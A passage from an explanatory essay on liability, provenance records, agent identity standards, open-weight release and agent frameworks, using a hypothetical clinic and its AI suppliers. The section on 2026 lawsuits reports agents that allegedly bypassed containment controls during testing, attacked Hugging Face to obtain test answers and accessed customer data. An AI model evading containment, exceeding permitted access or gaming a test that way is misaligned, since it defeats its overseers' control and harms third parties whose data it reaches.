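The objection about evidence is the most serious. Joint and several liability lets patients collect everything from one responsible company, but they first have to prove that the company is responsible. Courts have sometimes eased that burden. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that his shot hadn't. But both hunters were careless and in court, whereas the patients may not know that the translation agent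 exists, and two of the three companies may have done nothing wrong. Without logs of each exchange, the patients may be able to prove a case only against E or F.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require such logs and an identity for each agent that can be traced to its developer. Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose among three ways to divide the loss: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the agent in charge is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise.

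The presumption would suit this example best. The patients would start with a known defendant, and E could shift the loss by producing records showing where the leak happened, which would give it a reason to keep them. But the law would have to define "developer" carefully. C wrote the framework that runs the agent and B trained its model, and either might fit a loose definition even though E designed the product. The presumption would also be hard to apply if F had connected several companies' agents itself and none of them was clearly in charge.

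The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a simpler rule, under which whoever runs a model is liable for what it does, even without fault. This would work for open-weight models, since the injured person wouldn't have to find the original developer. But who pays would depend on where the software runs. E would pay if it hosted the agent, while if F installed the agent on a computer at the clinic, F would pay for harm caused by a design that only E could have corrected.

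Blycha and colleagues warn that holding the organisation behind the agent in charge strictly liable could discourage companies from using agents at all if they have no good way to manage or insure such a large risk. Some of that discouragement would be useful, since a clinic that can't insure an agent free to contact strangers' software should probably choose a more restricted one.

### The lawsuits and proposals of 2026

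The largest pending case in the United States concerns an AI supply chain with very few parties. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a July attack on Hugging Face, the model registry. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the site over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during security tests. Hugging Face found that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a test and had accessed five customer datasets.

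In *California v. OpenAI Foundation*, California accuses the foundation and a connected company, OpenAI Group PBC, of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state wants the court to stop the alleged practices, make the defendants give up any profits from them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

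Much of the dispute is about what OpenAI knew and disclosed. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

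A ruling could establish what precautions a developer must take when it tests dangerous agents, and whether a series of earlier escapes makes the next one foreseeable. Those answers would matter to E, which also has to decide how tightly to confine an agent. The case might also test AB 316 if OpenAI argued that its agents acted on their own. But AB 316 refers to harm to the plaintiff, which here is the state, so a court might decide that the law doesn't apply.

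OpenAI developed the models and ran the tests, and Hugging Face was the victim, so the case doesn't involve dividing a loss among independent contributors. No court will have to decide whether a company is responsible for a volunteer's tool, what a fine-tuner owes, or who covers the share of a supplier that nobody can find. Since the state wants penalties and orders more than damages, the judge may not have to calculate anyone's share of a loss.

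Other lawsuits have the same limitation. In September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* on a separate suit over attacks by OpenAI's agents, and on Anthropic's warning that the law on liability for autonomous AI is still unsettled. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). That case could clarify when an executive is personally liable, but not how responsibility passes between companies.

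The Trump administration would like lawsuits to achieve much of what regulation otherwise would. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. But it is unclear who counts as the creator, since A, B and E could each claim that another of them created the billing agent. Legal experts also doubt that current law is sufficient, partly because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone when an agent acts by itself.

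A bill in Congress from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft proposal from Representative Lori Trahan would go further and hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also sees the liability of model developers as a particular gap.

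The developer is an obvious choice to hold liable for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because it trained the ability to hack and was running the agents. In clinic F's case, the same rule could make A liable, even though A could not have known that a tool was dropping email addresses. A would also have trouble covering the cost, since it gives the model away and can't add an insurance premium to the price. A rule of this kind would work better if "developer" meant the maker of whichever part caused the harm, with E liable for the assembled product.

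## Tracing a failure to its source and warning everyone downstream

A rule that makes the maker of the faulty part pay is useful only if someone can find out which part was faulty. After the leak, clinic F has an angry patient and a copy of the email that went to the stranger. To trace that email back to a cause, an investigator needs records that someone chose to keep before anything went wrong.

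Four kinds of record matter most:

- **Versions.** The investigator needs the exact model, framework, tool and settings that were running. The safest label is a hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
- **Handoffs.** These are the text and data that passed between parts, such as what D's tool returned and what the model then asked for.
- **Permissions.** The record should show what the agent was allowed to do at that moment, and who had allowed it.
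- **Identity.** Each action needs the name of the agent, tool or person that took it.

No single instrument captures all four.

### Bills of materials and signatures

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, with their suppliers and versions. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets, and the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for them. E's list would name B's model, C's framework and D's tool, so if someone reported a flaw in one, E could check within minutes whether it was affected.

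The list describes the product as E built it and doesn't record what happened on a particular day. If D runs the tool server, E can list its address but not the code behind it. A skill that a clerk at F installs later won't appear. The list also depends on what suppliers disclose, since E can trace B's model back to A's only if B named its source. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, consider these lists a first step that is still immature as a record of security and provenance.

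A component's provenance is where it came from and how it was made. A publisher can support claims about provenance with a digital signature. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the file hasn't changed since.

A signature would have helped with only some of the attacks on agent tooling. The developer of postmark-mcp added the harmful line, so a signature on that version would have been valid. The attackers who hit LiteLLM had stolen the means to publish, so a separate signing key could have exposed them unless they had stolen that too. D's tool would pass every check because it is the tool D meant to publish.

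For a model, a signature can prove that B published certain weights, but not that B trained them as B describes. Someone could test that claim by repeating the training, but this takes B's data and a lot of computing power, and might still not produce identical weights.

### Agent identity

*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that it has quickly become common for people to give an agent their own password. When the agent sends an email, that person is logged as the sender. Fixed access keys are little better, because anyone who obtains the key can use it.

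NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. For the billing agent, this could work as follows:

1. F authorises the agent to answer a patient's question.
2. The records system issues a token that names the agent, covers one patient and expires within minutes.
3. The agent proves that it holds a secret key matching the token, so a thief can't use the token alone.
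4. If the agent passes the job on, the next agent gets a narrower permission that still refers to the original one.

The standards for the first three steps largely exist. Those for the fourth are still developing.

With such a system, an investigator can trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the permission. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes this aim. Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that two coalitions also want the limits of each delegation and the context of each transaction to be auditable.

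A record can go to the wrong person even when every identity is genuine and every permission is valid. NIST warns that people who face constant requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, so a clerk's approval in the log may be weak evidence that the clerk checked the request.

### Shared tracing formats

OpenTelemetry is a free, widely used standard for recording what software does. It gives each request a trace number and records each step as a "span", with its own number, the number of the step that caused it, and its start and end times. If every program passes the trace number along, E can join the records from its own product, C's framework and D's server into one timeline. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI add shared names for details such as which model and tool were used.

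The conventions make it optional to record prompts, tool inputs and results, because these often contain private data. Without these records, E's trace might show that D's tool finished normally in 200 milliseconds, but not that it left out an address. The timeline also breaks wherever one party doesn't pass on the trace number, which is most likely to happen between two companies.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

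NIST launched a programme on agent standards in February 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards, help for open protocols, and research on agent identity and security. The centre that runs the programme has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The part most relevant to tracing is a proposed project on agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked companies basic questions, including how an organisation might identify its agents and what information should accompany each one. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

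NIST used those comments in its August blog post, which promised practical guides and other publications. In October it released Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), and it scheduled a talk on next steps for 10 November. A related NIST project proposes sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. E can already use the older standards that NIST recommends, but the guidance specific to agents is still being developed, and E will be free to ignore it.

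According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project also does not aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might. It would therefore help F identify E's agent, but it would not help in the hardest case, where an insurer's agent had found an unknown translation agent by itself.

Existing systems fall short of even the narrower goal. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, told NIST that agents and their users expect finer control than today's identity systems provide. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports an official's statement that US federal agencies have no unified way to establish an agent's identity.

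### The leak with full records and with ordinary ones

Suppose E kept everything. The trace of the accidental leak would read roughly like this:

1. The mail server gives D's tool, version 2.3, a name, an address and the text of an email. The tool returns the name and the text.
2. B's model receives these with E's instructions, and requests the record of the patient with that name.
3. The records system checks the agent's token, which covers every patient, and returns the record.
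4. The model writes a reply and attaches the record.
5. C's framework sends the reply under a setting, chosen by E in March, that allows replies without approval.

An investigator can see in the first step that the address went into D's tool but was missing from its output. The signature shows that the tool was D's and not a tampered copy, and because the agent has its own credentials, the investigator can rule out a clerk.

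The investigator can then test the explanation by rerunning the same versions on the same email, with and without the address. A model's output can vary between runs, so each test needs repeating. If the model attached the record in 92 of 100 runs without the address and in 3 of 100 with it, the missing address would clearly matter. E can do this because it has a copy of B's weights. If E had rented a model online, the supplier might already have changed or withdrawn that version.

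A small integrator would probably have much less. Most of the applications that Majeed and colleagues examined kept logs, but a log may contain only tool names and call times. E's configuration might specify the latest version of D's tool, so nobody knows which version was running. If the agent used the clinic's shared mailbox password, the mail server would attribute the reply to the front office.

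F still has the stranger's original email, with the address at the top, so everyone would assume that the model saw the address and ignored it. E might complain to B, then add an instruction to check the sender's address. The model can't follow that instruction because D's tool still doesn't pass the address on, so the next stranger with a patient's name may get a record too.

It could also go wrong the other way. If D has fixed the tool since the leak, E's test will use the new version and work correctly. E might then conclude that the leak was a random mistake by the model.

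### How a warning travels downstream

Suppose D discovers the fault first but has no list of its users. In ordinary software, someone publishes a notice in a standard format, naming the affected versions. Tools such as Dependabot compare the notice with each project's list of components and alert the people whose projects use an affected version. D could therefore warn E without knowing that E exists, as long as E had an accurate list of components.

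This works much less well for models. Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged by January 2026. Some had code hidden in their files that runs when someone loads the model, which is the most familiar danger. Others had been secretly changed to produce manipulated outputs, or contained unsafe operations that run while the model is in use. The researchers searched GitHub for the models' exact names and used Hugging Face's data to find derived models and applications.

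| Where they looked | Flagged models that appeared there | Where those models had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One of the flagged models, medalpaca-7b, had 32 fine-tuned versions. Anyone who built on one of those would be in E's position, with a flaw two steps upstream. Of all 419 derived models, 43 were also flagged. That may understate how often flaws spread, since the scanner hadn't checked most versions of the one model the researchers followed closely.

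That model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 applications. The scanner had flagged it because its file format can run hidden code. Of its 24 fine-tuned versions, only four had moved to a safer format that stores only numbers. This is the study's closest evidence of how many people kept a flawed version. The study did not follow users over time, so it can't show how many saw a warning and kept using the model.

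The totals may be too high or too low. A model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone ran the model, and the most frequently mentioned flagged model was a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for testing. The automatic labels may sometimes be wrong. But the search missed private code and names that a program assembles as it runs.

The researchers also examined how 817 projects used the models, and found no code that checked where a model came from or whether its file matched a known hash. They identified 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its flaw, without protection. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or disabled an available safeguard against hidden code. In another 272, the loading function had no such safeguard, so telling developers to be more careful would not have been enough.

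Nguyen and colleagues propose putting the warning in the functions that download models. Many frameworks rely on the same few functions to fetch models from Hugging Face, so a warning there would reach developers who never visit a model's page. I think this is the most promising fix because only a few well-resourced maintainers would have to act, instead of thousands of companies like E.

It would do nothing about D's missing address. Vulnerability databases list security flaws, and a tool that works as documented doesn't have one. The same is true if B's fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals. E has to learn about such problems from release notes, its own tests and whatever suppliers choose to disclose.

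Even the makers of prominent agents disclose little about safety. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covered 30 widely used agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, four had published safety evaluations that covered the agent itself, not just the underlying model. Makers of the other agents may well have tested them, but customers have no way of knowing the results.

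### Objections to keeping more records

A complete log of the billing agent would contain patients' emails and medical records, which could then leak from the log too. NIST notes that access keys also often end up unprotected in logs. These risks are a serious objection to storing everything, but E can learn a lot from a smaller log. Recording only field names would show that D's tool returned "name" and "text" but no "address", without revealing anything about a patient.

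E could also store a hash of each handoff, made with a secret key so that an outsider can't reverse it by guessing. After a leak, the investigator would run the same version of D's tool on the email in F's mailbox and compare the hash of its output with the stored one. A match would show what the model had received. This works only if E pinned the tool's version and the tool always returns the same output for the same email.

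Trade secrets are easier to protect. A version number or a hash reveals almost nothing about how B trained its model. When an investigator needs more, B can show the details in confidence to a court or a regulator.

Identity rules could drive away people like D, who may not want to put a legal name on a free tool. But E can trace the tool without knowing D's legal name. E needs to know only that the same person published each version, and a signing key tied to a pseudonym can establish that. Patients may never find D to sue, which is another reason to make E cover D's share. Companies that run agents can reasonably face stricter identity rules, since they hold the permissions and usually have customers.

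Even a perfect record may not identify a single cause, and this objection has the least satisfying answer. Suppose the leak required both the missing address and the automatic reply. Fixing either would have prevented it, so D's design and E's setting each seem responsible for the whole loss. The Shapley value, a formula that averages over the possible orders of making the two fixes, assigns half the loss to each. But it doesn't account for E knowing that the agent handled medical records when D didn't.

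Records can show which changes would have stopped the leak. That is enough to choose a repair, and it is useful evidence in court. Dividing the blame still requires judging what each party should have known and done.

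## Whether open release speeds up research

Stricter duties for A, B and D would make publishing their work less attractive. The harm from that depends partly on how much open release speeds up AI research and which research it speeds up.

The most obvious gain from open release is that developers can reuse existing models. Based on the figures from the EU's compute test, B's fine-tuning took about 1/150,000 of the computing power A used for the original training. B could therefore work on medical billing without first raising the money to build a language model.

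Published weights also let many teams experiment with A's model at once, so together they can try far more changes than A's own staff could. If they publish their results, later teams can avoid repeating the work.

But open release can also slow progress. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model hopes to sell access to it, and customers will pay less if something nearly as good is free. If developers expect this, they may train fewer or smaller models, which would leave everyone with less to build on.

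### A head start or a faster pace

If a release puts researchers two months ahead of where they would have been, they will still be two months ahead in ten years.

Now suppose the release instead makes research 10% faster permanently. After t months the gain is 0.1 × t months, or 1.2 months in the first year. It exceeds the one-time gain of two months after 20 months and reaches a full year after ten years.

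A temporary speed-up puts research ahead by a fixed amount. If research runs 10% faster for six months and then returns to its old pace, it stays 0.6 months ahead of where it would have been. A study that follows researchers for only a few weeks after a release can't show whether a speed-up is temporary or permanent.

The overall effect also depends on how much of the field speeds up. If people who rely on open models produce a tenth of all progress, doubling their output makes the whole field only 10% faster.

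### What researchers did after LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers, including the weights from before any fine-tuning. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, used this release to test whether an open model only gives research a head start by replacing a worse model, or also sets off new research.

Habibi compared about 6,400 people who had contributed code to language-model papers with about 4,800 who had contributed to 20 large software projects outside AI, excluding Meta's staff. Habibi counted each person's weekly contributions on GitHub, mostly changes to code, over 21 weeks around the release. These counts were then compared with the person's average before the release.

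In the first week after the release, the language-model researchers' activity fell, probably because they were trying out the new model. It then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. Habibi estimates that activity rose by 40 to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period. Total activity rose more among academics than in industry. Only academics showed a clear increase in public code changes, which other people can reuse.

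Habibi tested two other explanations for the increase. The groups were already following somewhat different trends before the release, but allowing for those trends barely changed the result. OpenAI also released GPT-4 on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA. When Habibi used only the days before GPT-4's release, the increase was smaller but still clear, and the daily figures show no jump after it.

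These checks don't fully solve the problem, because the comparison group worked outside AI. ChatGPT had come out less than three months before LLaMA, and interest in language models was surging. Anything else that excited language-model researchers that spring would look like an effect of LLaMA. Habibi had a good reason to choose researchers outside AI, since LLaMA probably affected other AI researchers too, but that choice makes the size of the effect uncertain.

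Habibi's choice of researchers may also exaggerate the rise. Habibi collected the list of papers in January 2024, so some people may have counted as language-model researchers because of work they did after the release, when they would have been active even without Meta's release.

The percentages can also mislead because they average each person's own change. Going from one contribution a week to three, for example, counts as a 200% rise. The absolute increase was about 0.8 contributions per person per week.

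Even a perfect measure of activity wouldn't show how much faster models improved, because a contribution can be a new training method or a corrected typo, and a hundred people can run the same experiment. Habibi uses activity only as a stand-in for research effort and avoids strong causal claims. The study is reasonable evidence that releasing a good open model leads to more research, but weak evidence of how much more. A similar release today would probably have less effect, because researchers already have many open models.

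### Contests with open and hidden solutions

Programming contests measure progress more directly because every entry gets a score. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) uses them to test a mathematical model of how records are broken.

In the model, a solution has many components, and there are two ways to attempt a better one. A radical attempt starts again and replaces every component at random. An incremental attempt keeps the best solution so far and changes one component until it improves, then moves on to the next. After n attempts, the expected number of records grows roughly in proportion to

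n / ln n

where ln is the natural logarithm. If every attempt were an independent random try, the number would grow only as ln n. Between the 1,000th and the 10,000th attempt, the model's count of records grows about 7.5-fold, while the count from random tries grows by a third. Most of the difference comes from incremental steps.

Only people who can see the best solution can improve it incrementally. Everyone else has to improve a worse solution or make a large advance in one step. The model therefore predicts that records will be broken faster when solutions are public.

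Yin and Wang tested this on 19 contests in which people wrote programs for very hard computing problems. In the early contests, everyone could see and adapt everyone else's entries from the start. In later ones, the organisers hid the entries for the first two days. Yin and Wang compared these hidden phases with the first two days of the fully open contests, and with the open phases of the contests that had hidden entries. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases over the same length of time.

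In a separate set of data-science contests, where entries stayed hidden, secrecy benefited the current record holder, who kept setting new records at a nearly steady rate. Everyone else's chances fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts already made. In the model, the record holder's chance of a new record halves between the 100th and the 10,000th attempt, while everyone else's falls to a hundredth of what it was.

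Yin and Wang suggest that frontier AI works the same way, so open developers as a group should produce advances faster, while closed leaders keep an advantage over outsiders. Their data include records on 385 AI tasks, which follow the same general pattern as the contests, but Yin and Wang don't compare open and closed AI development, so they haven't tested this prediction.

The contests are a good analogy for work like B's, because fine-tuning a small model is fairly cheap, a test can score the result quickly, and other people can build on it the next day. They are a much weaker analogy for training a new frontier model. A single run can cost between $100 million and $1 billion, so there will never be thousands of attempts. Contestants could also read the winning program, whereas someone who downloads A's weights doesn't get the data or the training recipe.

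The contests also revealed the best solution anyone had, whereas open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones. An improvement to A's model may therefore set a record among open models without surpassing the best closed ones.

The figure of 2.3 also counts records without measuring how much each one improved the result. Openness favours small steps, so total progress may have grown by less. Some of the burst after the second day may also have been a one-time effect of contestants suddenly seeing two days of other people's ideas. The comparison with fully open contests avoids that problem, but those contests took place earlier and set different tasks.

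### What open models do to investment

Openness could slow AI down mainly by making it harder for developers to recover their costs. Contests don't test this effect, because no entrant has spent a billion dollars on an entry that the organisers then publish.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly a model loses its share of revenue, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A typical frontier model's share halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. To repay the cost of its training run, a frontier model would need to be earning roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of launch.

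Most of this pressure would exist without open models, because closed developers also overtake one another. Zhang and colleagues estimated the added effect of open models from the gap in capability between the frontier and the best open-weight model, which roughly halved over the period they studied. In their model of the market, that change raises the share of buyers who choose the open alternative from 19% to 39%. If three companies split the rest equally, each one's share falls from 27% to about 20%.

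They also calculate that if every closed developer stopped improving its models, each would lose about 66% of its market share a year to the open alternative, up from about 41% before the gap narrowed.

These figures are estimates from a model of demand, not counts of customers who switched to open models. The "open alternative" in the data also includes free services and small models that the researchers couldn't identify. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text, while a hospital with a long contract would switch much more slowly.

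More importantly, the study measures lost revenue share, not lost investment. A company that expects its next model to earn less has a reason to spend less on it, but one whose current model is losing customers also has a reason to release the next one sooner. The market was also growing so fast that the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned about as much on OpenRouter as it had just after launch, despite its much smaller share.

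The knowledge a developer gains from training also outlasts any single model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by about 40 to 50% a year, much more slowly than one model's revenue share. A model that loses money may therefore still help pay for its successors.

Total spending shows no sign of a collapse. The four largest American cloud companies planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. Most of that money goes to hardware rather than training models. Spending might have grown even faster without open competitors, but nobody can observe that alternative, so the effect of open release on investment remains unmeasured.

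Companies also choose which models to open. Habibi examined 86 models and found that those with a ten-point larger lead over the best open model, on a 100-point test of general ability, were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly. Developers thus tend to give away models that would have been hard to sell. This limits the damage to their own income, but not to the income of rivals who were charging for something similar.

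In Habibi's theory, open release can be a good investment for a company with many products, because outsiders improve the model and the company uses the improvements in everything it sells. The theory also predicts that once good open models exist, only large companies will find it worthwhile to train new ones. Openness could then leave frontier development to fewer companies without reducing the total they spend.

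### Safety research and capability research

People who want better models soon welcome faster research, but it worries people who think safety research needs more time. Their concern depends on whether open release speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

Suppose openness speeds up safety research by a fraction s and capability research by a fraction c. The amount of safety work that researchers finish before models reach a given level of capability then changes by a factor of

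(1 + s) / (1 + c)

If open release speeds up safety research by 10% and capability research by 2%, researchers finish about 8% more safety work before AI reaches a given level of capability. If the speedups are 5% and 10%, they finish about 5% less, even though they are working faster.

There is a good argument that open release speeds up safety research more than capability research. People who study how a model works inside need its weights, which safety researchers outside the leading companies badly lack. Capability researchers at closed companies already have the weights of their own models, so open release helps them much less.

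The opposing argument is that far more people outside those companies want to improve models' capabilities than their safety. Companies with closed models can also use what outsiders publish. But some outside progress would have happened without open release, because people can often build better agents around a closed model they pay to access.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the best survey of how researchers use open models. It covers about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models. Of these, 258 needed access to the weights (242 after removing duplicates). For comparison, the survey also covers 137 papers that used closed models, almost all of which only sent prompts to the model and studied its answers.

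The survey can't settle the argument about safety because the researchers recorded techniques, not purposes, and gave no count of safety papers. Examples from the survey show that the same technique can serve safety or another purpose.

| Technique | Share of papers that needed weights | Example from general AI research | Example from safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Teaching a model chemistry | Testing whether new training data weakens a model's refusals |
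| Examining the model's internals | 27% | Finding out which training data influenced a model | Designing images that break a model's safeguards, to expose the weakness |
| Modifying the model | 16% | Making it process long texts faster | Strengthening the layers that resist attempts to bypass safeguards |

Another 27% of the papers compressed models so they would run on cheaper hardware. This is mostly capability work, although it also helps poorly funded safety teams.

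Some papers can't be classified as either safety or capabilities research. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton used open models to develop a simpler way of training a model to follow people's preferences. This is a standard aim of alignment research, but the team also said that one of the resulting models was the strongest of its size.

In 2022, university researchers tested FlashAttention, a method that makes models run faster and use less memory, on GPT-2, an open model from 2019. The method became widely used well beyond its original purpose, and at least seven other papers in the survey relied on it. Once researchers publish a technique like this, closed developers can use it too, so open release can speed up frontier research even when the open model is far behind.

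The survey shows that open weights make more kinds of research possible, but it does not show how much sooner the results arrived. If Meta had kept Llama 2 private, some of the researchers would have used another open model. The sample also favours often-cited papers that name a model in the title or abstract.

Much of this research didn't need the newest models. Of the 258 papers, 49 used GPT-2, although later versions of GPT had long surpassed it. An old model may be good enough for questions about how language models work in general. But a safety problem that appears only in very capable models can't be studied on GPT-2, so outsiders need recent open weights or help from a company with closed models to study it.

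Such a company could give selected safety researchers deep access without publishing the weights. This could raise s with much less effect on c. Some useful work already needs only limited access. For example, the tests of whether new training data weakens refusals used an open model and GPT-3.5, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service.

Miller and colleagues point out that companies have reasons to keep such access narrow, including the risk of exposing trade secrets. Researchers would also depend on terms that the company can change. During the survey, OpenAI cut customers' limit on fine-tuning data from 1 GB to 512 MB. Access on those terms would suit a short audit better than a years-long project.

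## How much agent frameworks add to what a model can do

C publishes a framework instead of a model. If a good framework makes models much more capable, C can advance what AI can do without training a model, and so can thousands of other people. If a framework adds little, publishing it mainly lets more people use abilities that models already have.

### The 2023 estimate

An early case for a large effect came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, and expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain":

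gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the amount needed to train an equally good model without the technique. Most techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any fine-tuning they needed typically used less than 1% of the computing power of the original training.

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many can improve an existing one. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested that developers leave a safety margin for later improvements when they decide whether to release a model.

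Davidson and colleagues mostly listed techniques other than agent frameworks, such as prompts, better fine-tuning data, and ways of generating many answers and picking the best. Among the techniques closest to a modern agent framework, they had enough data to estimate a gain for only one, an agent called LATS. On short programming exercises, LATS matched a model with more than ten times the training compute, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. All their estimates came from other people's experiments, and they did not have high confidence in any single estimate.

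The LATS figure also compares the framework with almost none, just a model shown a few solved examples. Anyone building an agent today can choose among many free frameworks, so it is more useful to know how much a better framework adds over a weaker one.

### Separating the framework from the model

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares different frameworks with the same model, and different models with the same framework. It uses SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real problems in open-source software and automatic tests check the result. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in the first run of each combination of model and framework, leaving out the 45 hardest tasks.

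| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7 | 66.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 93.1 |

Claude Code is Anthropic's commercial coding agent, and OpenCode is an open-source product with similar features. The third framework, mini-SWE-agent, is also open-source and gives the model a single tool for running commands.

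Changing the framework (within a row) changes the score by 0.2 to 9.2 points, while going from the weakest model to the strongest (within a column) raises it by 21 to 27 points.

Part of any gap between frameworks is luck, because an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks each time it runs. When Liu and Han ran DeepSeek's model again, the gap between its best and worst framework grew from 0.2 to 3.4 points. Someone who saw only the second run could have concluded that the frameworks really differed.

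On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the framework typically changed 13% of the results. Rerunning the same model and framework also typically changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

How much the model matters depends on which models one compares, and those in the table range from a fairly small open-weight model to one of Anthropic's best. A minor upgrade can add very little. In Claude Code, Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the hardest tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37.

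### Comparisons on other tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it tested three open-weight models in three frameworks on 642 longer programming tasks. The best and worst frameworks differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. The choice of model explained about nine times as much of the variation in results as the choice of framework. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every framework, which left little room for a better framework to improve their results.

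*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests agents on professional work, such as preparing financial workbooks or instructions for machine tools. The best agent fully solved only 24% of the tasks. With GPT-5.5 as the model, five frameworks scored between 19.1% and 24.0%. With the open-source agent OpenClaw as the framework, 14 models scored between 4.3% and 21.1%. OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did about as well as the commercial product Cursor, which scored 20.7%. Three of the five frameworks had only one run with GPT-5.5, so the smaller gaps between frameworks may be due to chance.

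METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether commercial agents can complete longer tasks than simple frameworks can. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, normally uses two frameworks of its own: a plain loop, and one in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before each step. METR resampled its results many times and counted how often each framework did better. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. OpenAI's Codex beat METR's other framework in only 14.5% of the samples with GPT-5.

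METR quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to check whether it had run out, but the result barely changed. The test may still understate how much these products help programmers, because companies design them for people who check in on the work, and METR's agents worked alone.

Frameworks differ much more in cost than in success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three frameworks with two models on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, but the amount of text the model processed per solved task differed 40-fold. In Liu and Han's tests with GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in the number solved. A cheaper framework lets more people afford to run the best agent, though it doesn't improve that agent's performance.

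### Bad matches between model and framework

Some combinations of model and framework do much worse than either part would suggest. The largest gap is in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents could rerun the code behind scientific papers and report the results. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of 39 tasks in Codex but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a framework written specifically for this benchmark.

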